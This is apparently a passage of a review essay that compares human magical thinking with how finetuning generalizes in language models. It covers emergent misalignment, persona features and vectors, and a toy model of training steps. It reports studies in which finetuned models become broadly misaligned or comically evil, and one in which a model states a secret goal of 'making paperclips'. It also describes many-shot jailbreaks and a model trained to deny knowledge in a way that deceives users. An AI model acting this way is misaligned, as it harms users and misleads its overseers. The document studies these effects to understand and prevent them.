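In the Llama family, models finetuned to follow instructions generally leaked more than those that were only pretrained. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this finetuning rewards less generic answers, and an answer about eucalyptus is less generic than one about pizza. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

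Some of the leaks look like strong evidence for Shweder's kind of confusion. One prompt described a woman who got cold feet before speaking. Asked what she had hurt the next day, GPT-4o chose her ankle. When another prompt described a man who had received the green light for a project, GPT-3.5 gave him a bright green envelope. The literal meaning of an idiom is no evidence of what happens next, so the only connection is between the words.

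Other leaks may be good guesses. A man who watches flamenco may well be in Spain, where paella is a likely dinner. When GPT-4o wrote a story about a child called Coral, it gave her a seaside town, a basket of shells and some playful dolphins. Authors choose names that suit their characters, so a model that has learned how children's stories work should place a Coral by the sea. Even the school bus driver could be a sensible continuation. Writers rarely mention that a man likes yellow unless it is relevant, and in a riddle or a picture book it might well be relevant to his job.

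Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a connection stronger than you would expect from natural text. But the Leak-Rate compares each answer with the model's own answer to a control prompt, not with natural text. It therefore shows that the extra word influenced the model, but not how much influence would have been reasonable. The recipe examples are harder to justify, because few cooks choose food to match the color of the pan. When asked for something to cook in a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes, and for a white pan it suggested chicken alfredo.

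### The stew on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that people and models share a more general habit than leakage, so leakage may not be just a quirk of language models. They gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In one, a cup of coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the coffee get warmer or colder? It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, and 79% of people got this right. When the problem used a stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly.

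People answered 71% of the problems correctly overall. They were better at judging whether Chicago was still north of Ali after he turned around than whether a painting was, although turning around doesn't move the city or the painting. When people in a second group got a problem wrong and saw it again later, they tended to make the same mistake, and some defended it in writing, so the errors weren't just lapses of attention.

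Many models did poorly on the same problems as people. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model that scored 61%, matched people most closely. Its preference for the right answer correlated at .89 with people's accuracy across the 22 types of problem. Simple measures of how common or predictable the wording was did not explain the similarity between people and models.

Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They changed either a detail that shouldn't affect the answer (e.g., "painting" to "mountain") or a relation that should (e.g., "north" to "south"). They then identified the heads through which each kind of change most affected the answer. Switching off the heads that responded mainly to details made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded mainly to relations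 did less damage than switching off heads at random.

The paper concludes that the models answer like people because they match patterns, and that people probably do the same. The claim about models has better support, because it was tested by switching off parts of the models, and no comparable test was done on people. Switching off the detail heads also reduced the model's accuracy more, so some of the lost resemblance to people may be a side effect of damaging the model.

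It also isn't clear that the law of similarity explains this result. A stew doesn't look like a stove or mean anything similar. The two are associated because stews are usually on stoves. People and models seem to have let what usually happens override what the problem stated. That is a mistake about likelihood, but it may not have involved likeness. The experiment supports the broader claim that familiar associations can override stated facts in both people and models. Shweder's view depends on that claim, but other views could be consistent with it too.

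The tendency may also fade as models improve. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% on the problems and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above people. Their answers were less like people's because they avoided many of the common mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan think these models may simply be better at matching patterns, but they couldn't examine the models' inner workings to check.

### Separating likeness from co-occurrence

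If models mistake likeness for likelihood, a trained trait should spread to whatever is close to it in meaning, even when the two don't go together in reality. Emergent misalignment fits this prediction, since insecure code and a wish to harm humans are both bad. It also fits the other views, since people who deliberately plant security holes often do mean harm. A better test would use pairs of traits that are either similar in meaning or found together in reality, but not both.

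English uses the word "cold" for both soup and people, but there is no obvious reason to expect people who like cold soup to be unfriendly. If finetuning a model to recommend cold dishes made it curt with users, that would look very much like the law of similarity. By contrast, writers who spell "colour" with a *u* tend to give temperatures in Celsius, though spelling and temperature scales have nothing in common. If finetuning a model on British spelling made it switch to Celsius, co-occurrence would be the natural explanation. The likeness view would be hard to defend if experiments kept finding that training spreads between things that occur together, and never between things that are merely alike.

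Such a test is hard to run because models learn word meanings from the surrounding text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar representations, so a model's own measure of likeness already depends on co-occurrence. Researchers would do better to get likeness from human judges and co-occurrence from counts, and to do both before any finetuning.

These counts come from pretraining text, and the part of that text that deals with character consists largely of people's descriptions of each other. That makes it more like Newcomb's later ratings than his on-the-spot records. If Shweder was right about people, much of this part already treats loud boys as talkative ones. A model that did the same would be wrong about the boys, but it would have learned this magical thinking from us, by accurately predicting what we write.

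Romer and Revelle's argument about scoring also applies to models. Suppose researchers finetune a model to be arrogant and then have another model grade its answers for coldness. The grader may well mark an arrogant answer as cold because the two words overlap in meaning. The finetuned model would then appear to have become colder too, even if it had only become more arrogant. It would be safer to measure behaviour that couldn't count as the trained trait. For example, after training a model to boast, researchers could check whether it starts leaving mistakes in users' spreadsheets, which a grader wouldn't confuse with boasting.

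## The view that models make reasonable inferences about who is speaking

Suppose a model trained to boast started leaving mistakes in users' spreadsheets. Boasting and bad arithmetic aren't similar in meaning, but people who boast about their work may also be careless with it. If pretraining text reflects that, the model could infer from the boasts in its training examples what kind of character it is playing, and make the mistakes that character would make.

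Marks and colleagues call this idea the persona selection model, where "model" means a theory about language models. They published it in February 2026 and do not claim it is original. They credit Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who both wrote in 2022 about language models as simulators of agents and characters. They also credit later work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, Murray Shanahan and colleagues, Steven Byrnes, and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

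### Training examples as clues

According to the theory, pretraining leaves a language model with a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant in a dialogue might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each finetuning example pairs a request with a reply, and training on it shifts weight toward the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that reply. A range of possible Assistants remains after finetuning, so chance and the prompt affect which one appears in a given conversation.

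On this view, prompts give the model evidence about who is speaking, much as finetuning does. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training, contain a long series of examples in which an assistant agrees to harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think these work because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant agrees to everything. A name in a system prompt would be weaker evidence of the same kind.

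The updating follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. The table uses invented starting probabilities and chances of a flaw to show how this could work for a model that sees the Assistant put undisclosed security flaws into code.

| Type of programmer | Starting probability | Chance of a flaw | After one flaw | After two flaws |
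|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Careless | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

For the first flaw, multiplying the second column by the third gives 0.009, 0.009 and 0.005, which add up to 0.023. The probability of malice is therefore 0.005 ÷ 0.023, or about 0.22, and carelessness is still more likely. But a malicious programmer is five times as likely as a careless one to leave each flaw, so the second flaw makes malice more likely than carelessness. If the user had asked for a flaw, all three programmers would presumably have written one, and the probabilities would not have changed. This is roughly how Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting.

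A fourth hypothesis poses a problem for this account. The speaker could be an assistant who is decent in every other way but always puts security flaws in code. If this character has an invented starting probability of 1 in 10,000, the malicious programmer starts out 100 times as likely. But the fourth character writes a flaw every time and the malicious programmer only half the time, so each flaw halves that ratio, and after seven flaws the fourth character is the more likely of the two.

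In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of flawed code, and it still became broadly misaligned. A strict Bayesian reasoner that considered the fourth character possible would have settled on it long before the 6,000th example, unless malicious characters plant flaws nearly every time. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of their theory, in which finetuning is roughly equivalent to Bayesian updating, and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence. They claim only that training "can be viewed as" updating.

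### The toxic persona feature

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from studying what happens inside models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler components called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

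The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after finetuning on bad advice. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether the model misbehaved. Ten features had especially strong control over misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models.

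Several of the other nine features have more to do with sarcasm than malice. One responds to long passages of sarcastic bad advice and another to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. This fits the theory well, because someone who gives absurd advice about car maintenance may be joking. Models finetuned on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical answers than models finetuned on subtly wrong advice, and their feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active.

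Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding models for wrong answers. This training provided only a score, so the models can't have picked up a villainous tone from examples. Personas other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy persona," still appeared in the written reasoning of some models.

Marks and colleagues conclude that finetuning steers a model toward character types it learned in pretraining, rather than creating misalignment from scratch. The experiments support this, but the method probably favoured that conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text, so it would have had trouble detecting a concept the model first learned in finetuning. Marks and colleagues acknowledge more generally that concepts carried over from pretraining may simply be easier for researchers to interpret.

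### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are a simpler way to find a trait inside a model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. Researchers have a model answer the same questions under two opposite prompts, such as one that calls for an evil character and one that calls for a harmless character. They average the model's activations for each set of answers and subtract the harmless average from the evil one. The difference is the persona vector, a direction in the model's activations, and adding it while the model writes makes its answers more evil. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found that prompts and finetuning can both move a model along such directions.

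If finetuning selects a character that the model learned in pretraining, these directions should exist before finetuning starts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked this in OLMo-3, a seven-billion-weight model whose developers released copies saved throughout pretraining. The copies couldn't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so the researchers described a man called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue stories about what he would do if, for example, he found his neighbour's wallet. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining.

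They then added these early vectors to the activations of the finished assistant, and its own answers changed in the same way. Alex is a third party in a story, so this is good evidence that models represent the assistant's character partly in the same way as they represent anyone else's. But the earliest vectors were only loosely aligned with the final ones, and traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil reached full strength early, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

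### The Assistant Axis

If the Assistant is one character among many, we should be able to locate it among the others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They then found the direction in each model's activation space along which the roles differed most. In all three models, roles such as analyst and reviewer were near one end, and fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards were near the other. The default persona was very close to the analysts' end. The paper defines the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to this default persona.

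Moving a model away from the default Assistant persona along this axis makes it more likely to adopt another persona. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it was a language model developed in China. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing models toward the Assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. But angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave harmful answers more often, so distance alone doesn't determine how harmful a persona is.

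Lu and colleagues showed something slightly weaker than Marks and colleagues' claim that the same axis exists in models before any post-training. They extracted the axis from finished assistants and added it to the activations of models that had only been pretrained. Those models then described their jobs more often in terms of supportive professions such as therapy and consulting, and less often in religious terms. When the pretrained version of one model read the finished assistant's role-played answers, its activations also varied along nearly the same main directions as the assistant's. So pretrained models probably already had the idea of a helpful professional, but the researchers relied on finished assistants to find the axis.

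### A route is not a reason

These studies show that traits learned in pretraining can carry behaviour from one topic to another, but not that the model infers anything. Finetuning on bad advice might strengthen a toxic persona because that persona best explains the advice, or because the persona makes bad advice more likely and training strengthens whatever does that. Wang and colleagues' account is compatible with both. The likeness view could also explain the toxic persona feature, since a model that lumped bad things together might well have a direction that they all share.

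Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to distinguish inference from a by-product of training, using one model with 14 billion weights. The model read identical replies after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Because the replies were the same, any difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. Blocking this difference throughout finetuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But blocking the speaker difference also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples, so it had nothing to generalize.

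Another of Nadaf's results favours inference more clearly. A fixed amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment when Nadaf spread it over four topics. Neither the variety of the data nor simply combining separately trained changes could fully explain the increase. This favours inference because bad advice on four topics is harder to attribute to ignorance of one of them.

The inference view also predicts that insecure code will do less harm if the prompts present it as material for a security course, and the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment had found this. In Nadaf's model, the first training step showed only a slight difference in the predicted direction, and a step on harmless chat pushed the model toward misaligned answers more strongly than a step on insecure code did. After 375 steps, the models trained on the course material gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0%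 of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the others. Misalignment was weak in all of these models, so the results fail to show the predicted effect but are little evidence of the opposite one.

### What the magician gets right

Practitioners of sympathetic magic may also start from a reasonable inference. Frazer explained magic as a mistaken association of ideas. Hong objects that people can easily tell a man from an image of him, and that Frazer doesn't explain why such a mistake would arise. Hong instead traces both laws to real patterns, such as the tendency of similar things to change together.

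Things near each other tend to be alike, and this pattern, which geographers call positive spatial autocorrelation, is the relevant one for the law of contagion. The opposite pattern, in which neighbours are unusually different, is rare. Hong cites research that found it in only 8 of 361 plant-breeding trials and in 80 of 2,801 distributions of population density within US counties. Nearby things also tend to change together, so a farmer who sees his neighbour's cows fall ill is reasoning well if he expects his own to be next.

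People go wrong when they try to use the pattern. In Hong's account, someone who tries to harm an enemy through a doll first creates a resemblance or contact and then relies on it. But creating a resemblance doesn't create whatever normally makes similar things change together. Two cows may fall ill together because they drink the same water, but a wax cow doesn't share that cause of illness with a real one.

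Finetuning a model on flawed code involves a similar intervention. An unexplained flaw in ordinary text is a clue about the programmer, but a researcher chose to include every flaw in the finetuning examples. Someone who knew this would learn nothing about the Assistant's character from the flaws, just as the student who put the cyanide label on the bottle learned nothing about the sugar. If Hong is right that magical thinking is a usually reliable inference applied where the usual causes are missing, a model's inference could be both reasonable and magical.

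Scorching a doll does nothing to the enemy, but a model's inference about the Assistant becomes true even if it began without good grounds. If the model takes flawed code as a sign that the Assistant is malicious, the Assistant becomes malicious, because it has no character apart from the one the model gives it.

### Villains in the training text

A sound inference can still go wrong if it starts from misleading frequencies, and a language model learns its frequencies from text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the features that control emergent misalignment in four open models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and characters intent on harm.

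Stories are a poor guide to how often programmers are malicious. A fictional saboteur who plants a flaw usually has something worse planned, but most real flaws come from tired or badly trained people, who rarely appear in stories. Suppose that training on stories about saboteurs raised the invented starting probability of malice from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowered the probability of a careful programmer by the same amount. One flaw would then raise the probability of malice to 0.59 instead of 0.22.

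Such expectations would be a bad basis for an assistant that real people use, even if they would suit a thriller writer. The label "AI" can also bring in expectations from fiction. When Marks and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, it went on to say that the goal was "making paperclips," a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. As a remedy, they propose adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data.

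### Prediction or hindsight

One reader of Marks and colleagues' post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code never learned to write secure code, so if finetuning on it had left models as well-meaning as before, the theory's supporters could have said they expected this. One co-author replied that the flaws in the training examples don't look like ordinary accidents, because the user asks for something harmless and the reply includes a vulnerability for no apparent reason.

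The worked example suggests that both have a point. After one flaw, the programmer is still more likely to be careful or careless than malicious. But the probability of malice has risen from 1% to 22%, and the theory requires only a rise. That is a real prediction but a weak one, because it gives the direction of the change without its size. The size depends on how often each type of character leaves flaws, and those rates had to be invented for this example.

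The finding that persona vectors form early in pretraining is better support, since it came three months after the post and could have turned out otherwise. Nadaf tested a more demanding prediction, and it failed. Nadaf argues that if the strongest version of the inference view is right, a model's weights should be able to move in some direction with almost no loss of existing performance, which would explain why its character shifts so easily. Nadaf found no such direction, and small changes along the persona directions reduced performance about seven times as much as changes along random ones. Marks and colleagues never made this prediction, so its failure counts only against one mathematical version of their idea.

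Simple curve-fitting also competes with theories of character as a way to predict generalization. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a trained trait will appear on a new topic from how often it appears on the trained one, without asking what sort of person would have it. Supporters of the persona selection model could make a comparable forecast, which would be hard to dismiss as hindsight if it succeeded. Before any finetuning, they could have a pretrained model write about characters who show one trait, count how often those characters also show another, and use the counts to predict which traits will spread.

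### How much of the behaviour belongs to the character

Some model behaviour doesn't look like any character's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the sum was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is portraying a knowledgeable assistant badly. They compare such mistakes to a fictional character saying that water boils at 50°C because the novelist believes it.

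This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If humanlike behaviour is evidence for the theory and strange behaviour is treated as a failure of skill, very little can count against it. The explanation would be more convincing if these errors became rarer as models became more capable, without training aimed at the errors.

A coin-flip experiment is harder to explain as a reasonable inference about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would get a probability problem about dice, and tails meant it would have to write a script for poisoning a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, the coin came up heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 variations, the finished model favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the pretrained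 model it was built from typically gave both outcomes about even odds.

The Assistant's character doesn't affect how a user's coin lands, so this looks more like wishful thinking than inference. Marks and colleagues count it as evidence against the most extreme version of their view, that a finished assistant still only predicts text. One explanation they offer is that the Assistant's traits leak into whatever the model writes. This wouldn't require the model to infer anything about who is speaking.

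They are also unsure whether the characters are the only source of goals in an AI system. At one extreme, the language model has alien goals of its own and only pretends to be the Assistant. At the other, it is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism for choosing which character appears. A model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics might learn to play a liar, or it might learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics came up. In the second case, the user would be deceived even though no character had lied, and asking what sort of person would say this would lead to the wrong conclusion.

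Marks and colleagues say their theory did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could in future. Other research suggests that persona changes differ in kind. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared models finetuned to play characters with emergently misaligned ones. Learning to play a character had surprisingly little effect on what a model internally treated as true, but emergent misalignment changed it broadly, including on subjects far from the harmful training examples.

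*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that finetuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. It found that models answering questionnaires in a variety of roles expressed those roles more crudely after such finetuning than before. Evidence that the Assistant is malicious would be a reason for a model to change how it plays the Assistant, but not a reason to become worse at playing other characters.

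## The view that no belief or inference is needed

When a model becomes worse at playing other characters after training on harmful data, this may be a side effect of changing weights that the model also used to play them. That could happen without any judgment about what the Assistant is like. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer made a similar argument about people in *Do people ever engage in “magical thinking”?* (2011), a post on the website Cognition and Culture. He accepts the results of experiments like the one with the sugar bottles but doesn't think they show magical thinking.

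### A glass labeled "vomit"

Boyer's main example is a variant of the sugar bottles, with two glasses of water from the same pitcher, one labeled "H2O" and the other "vomit." People prefer to drink from the glass labeled "H2O," even when they write the labels themselves. The usual explanation is that they faintly believe there is something bad in the other glass.

Boyer objects that this explanation assumes that the mind stores its beliefs in one place and consults them whenever it makes a choice. He thinks the mind is instead a collection of specialized systems, or modules, which respond to different kinds of information and compete to influence what a person does. The choice of glass then happens like this:

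1. The word "vomit" is one of the cues that set off a threat-detection module, which pushes the person away from that glass.
2. Knowledge that could cancel the push, such as "I wrote this label myself," isn't in a form that this module can take in.
3. Other systems can use that knowledge, but it implies only that the glasses are the same, so they produce no preference.
4. Most of the mind has no stake in a choice between two glasses of water, so the small push decides it.

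None of these steps includes a belief that the glass contains vomit. The module only has to register that the word stands for something dangerous. Gendler's aliefs also explain the hesitation without a belief, but Boyer explains why such a weak reaction can determine what someone chooses.

About a third of the jurors in Philadelphia said they would pay to avoid wearing a murderer's clean sweater, but a push that works only as a tie-breaker should stop mattering once there is something else to consider, such as money. Boyer could answer that the push is sometimes strong enough to outweigh a little money, but he would then need a way to measure its strength without relying on the choices it is supposed to explain. The "not poison" label raises a similar problem, because its weaker effect could mean either that the module partly processes "not" or that another system partly overrules the module,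 and Boyer's account allows either.

### Conditioning and the spider charm

Gordon Ingram, a reader who replied to Boyer, thought ordinary conditioning was enough to explain the result. People have learned to associate the word "vomit" with something disgusting, so drinking from the glass would make them feel bad, and they are right to expect this. Ingram asked whether any experiment contradicted this explanation. It is simpler than Boyer's because it doesn't depend on how the mind is divided up. It fits cyanide less well, since few students have had a bad experience with cyanide, and the word's effect would have to come from stories and warnings. But conditioning doesn't involve a magical belief either, and Ingram later acknowledged that he had misread Boyer and that they agreed on this point.

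Another reader, Nick Connolly, suggested that people don't want to be seen drinking from such a glass, or wearing Hitler's sweater, because of what others might think. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people in Philadelphia imagined wearing the murderer's sweater alone in their rooms.

Boyer's argument is less convincing when he applies it to deliberate magic. He suggests that someone who paints a spider on a photograph of a neighbour to make the neighbour ill doesn't need a magical belief either. In his account, people act on impulses from their mental modules and then explain themselves with whatever ideas their culture provides, so an American student says "it's silly but I can't help it," while someone elsewhere says that magic works.

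Several readers disagreed with Boyer. Paulo Sousa thought it would be hard to explain what the painter says and does unless the painter believes that the spider causes illness. Ingram pointed out that conditioning would not explain the behaviour unless the painter had seen the charm work many times, though he allowed that painting the spider might just make an angry person feel better. Jesper Sørensen, whose research on magic Boyer cites, agreed with Boyer about the experiments but not about charms. He argued that finding a doll full of pins under your door might frighten you automatically, but making the doll and burying it at a neighbour's door takes a fairly stable belief about what it might do.

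These objections seem right, because a reaction to a threat doesn't supply a plan for harming someone else. Boyer also says that people who call their reluctance silly behave the same way as people who blame bad magic. Ingram's reply suggests that putting medicine in the glass could tell the two groups apart. A sick person who thought the label was silly could ignore it and drink, but one who sincerely believed in the bad magic might not.

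Boyer's argument therefore works better for reactions to labels than for planned magic. Reactions are the relevant case for the comparison with models, because the experiments on models mostly measure how a label or a lesson changes their output.

### One training step

Researchers can describe the spread of a trained behaviour without mentioning beliefs. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyses how a single training step on one example changes a model's answer to another. The change depends mainly on how far the model's answer to the training example was from the target, and on how similarly the model processes the two examples.

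Suppose a toy model scores how likely each prompt is to get a harmful answer by adding up one weight for each feature of the prompt. A request for code has the features "request for help" and "code." A message from a bored user has "request for help" and "boredom." A line of French verse has "French" and "verse." All the weights start at −1, so every prompt scores −2. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^−score) converts this score to a 12% chance of a harmful answer.

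Now train the model once to give a harmful answer to the request for code. The target is 100%, so the gap is 0.88. The step adds the gap, multiplied by a learning rate, to the weight of every feature in the training prompt. For any other prompt, this means:

change in score = learning rate × gap × number of features shared with the training prompt

With a learning rate of 1, which is unrealistically high, the results are:

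| Prompt | Features shared | Score after the step | Chance of harm before | Chance of harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for code | 2 | −0.24 | 12% | 44% |
| Bored user | 1 | −1.12 | 12% | 25% |
| French verse | 0 | −2.00 | 12% | 12% |

The model is now twice as likely to give the bored user a harmful answer, although the training example had nothing to do with boredom. The feature the two prompts share is a request for help, which doesn't resemble harm and isn't evidence of a malicious speaker.

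If the next step trains the model to give the bored user a harmless answer, the chance of harm falls from 25% to 17% for that user but only from 44% to 38% for the request for code. Repeating both steps would teach the model to limit the harmful behaviour to code, but a dataset that contains only code leaves out the second step.

Because real models don't have a short list of features to count, researchers can compare gradients, the directions in which two examples would push the model's weights. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes using gradient similarity to indicate whether editing one fact, such as Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, will also change a related one, such as the language he speaks.

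The arithmetic would be the same if the shared feature were "the speaker is malicious," as it would be under the persona selection model. But if shared weights are the whole explanation, behaviours should also spread through features unrelated to the speaker.

### Vermilion water

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, describe a case that looks like this. They trained language models on 1,320 odd texts, one at a time. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water. For polluted water, its output included "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion."

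The probability that the model gave a word before training predicted how much the word would spread. Words that the model had given less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing where they did tended to turn up elsewhere after training, while less surprising words hardly spread. This fits Ren's analysis, in which a larger gap produces a larger change.

The vermilion water is hard to explain as an inference about the speaker, unless the model inferred that the speaker was obsessed with vermilion. The likeness view explains it better, because the word spread mostly to other sentences about colour and much less to sentences about jobs or countries. Two sentences may share weights because they are alike.

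Some apparent self-knowledge may have an equally simple explanation. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) finetuned a Google model to choose risky options without telling it that they were risky. The model then described itself as risk-seeking. The finetuning was stored in a small set of added weights, which pushed the model's activations in nearly the same direction whatever the text was about, even for a passage on the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a single fixed vector instead of these weights worked at least as well.

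Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the model already used a representation of risk for many purposes, so one constant push affected both its choices and its description of itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this analysis to models finetuned on insecure code. The effect of a constant push suggests that a model can describe itself correctly without having reasoned about its training. It doesn't rule out a persona, since a persona vector is also a fixed direction.

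### Traces of training in unrelated text

If narrow finetuning often adds a constant push, that push should be detectable even when the model reads text unrelated to its training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 such models. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad advice about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six were emergently misaligned, six played a word-guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats.

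The researchers ran each finetuned model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary texts. They subtracted the original's activations from the finetuned model's at each of the first five tokens, which are words or parts of words, and averaged the differences. They used software to find the words associated with these differences. They also amplified the differences and added them to the finetuned model's activations while it generated text.

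For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments." When the researchers added the amplified difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks. Across model types, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the finetuning.

To check that they weren't reading too much into these clues, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With the clues and five test prompts, the agent identified at least the broad aim of the finetuning in 91% of cases. Without the clues, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 test prompts. It got most of the details right in 30% of cases with the clues and 1% without them.

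Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a model learns something that helps on its training examples but not elsewhere. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push toward cakes improves the model's predictions on those documents. When they removed the constant push from three models, the models got worse at predicting the finetuning documents. Two of them also got better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect from overfitting, but the third did not.

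Unrelated text in the training data weakened the traces, much as the harmless answer did in the toy model. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 finetuning documents weakened them substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent could on average identify no more than the general topic. Adding ordinary text also made some models, especially one from the Llama family, learn the false facts less well.

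These results show that narrow training can affect how a model processes almost anything, including text with no Assistant in it. An inference about the Assistant's character wouldn't explain why a model's activations contain traces of cakes when it reads a random web page. But these traces don't necessarily change the model's behaviour. The researchers had to amplify the activation differences to make the model mention stocks in the joke, and the agent often couldn't find the training topic by prompting alone.

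The broad finetuning that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace of this kind. Experiments on emergent misalignment usually use narrow finetuning, so they may exaggerate how far a lesson spreads in a model trained on varied data.

### Do separate lessons share weights?

Removing weights gives more direct evidence that they are shared. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified weights that supported a finetuned model's bad answers on one topic but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They set those weights to zero in the original model before finetuning it. The model still learned to give bad advice on the training topic, but it was less misaligned on other topics than a model finetuned with those weights intact. In most cases, removing weights found with one kind of bad advice, such as medical, also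 reduced the misalignment caused by finetuning on another, such as financial. Removing random weights didn't have this effect.

Nadaf had not managed to block the spread without also blocking the narrow lesson. But the weights that Orgad and colleagues removed may represent a malicious character. Their result therefore shows that different lessons spread partly through the same weights, but not what those weights represent.

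Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested something closer to the similarity in Ren's analysis. They found that finetuning shifted a model's activations in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test questions. The shifts were more similar for questions whose activations had overlapped more with those for the training prompts before finetuning. This pattern was strong in a middle layer but much weaker in the last one, and the researchers compared shifts in activations, not how harmful the answers were.

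Superficial details of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once largely because the answers differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. An answer's length is weak evidence of whether its author is malicious, so this sensitivity is easier to explain as a side effect of training than as an inference about character.

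### Human words for models

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the idea of a persona may be "more high level and correlational than mechanistic." Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue more broadly against relying on human-centred concepts. They used software to check whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" wherever a research abstract mentioned a system such as a language model. Among abstracts about large language models, the share with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

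That only shows how researchers write. Ibrahim and Cheng care more about the assumptions behind the words, such as the idea that humanlike behaviour in a model needs a human kind of explanation. For example, researchers who call a model sycophantic when it agrees too readily may try to fix the problem with prompts about independence. Researchers who say a model deceives may take its answers in one situation as evidence of a lasting trait. "Magical thinking" is open to the same criticism, because the term can lead people to look for a mistaken belief when the cause might be a narrow dataset.

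Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to ban such concepts, and they acknowledge that human analogies have led to advances. They also approve of describing models as playing roles, if researchers do so precisely. Their criticism therefore applies more to claims that the underlying model is vain or malicious than to the persona selection model, in which the traits belong to a character.

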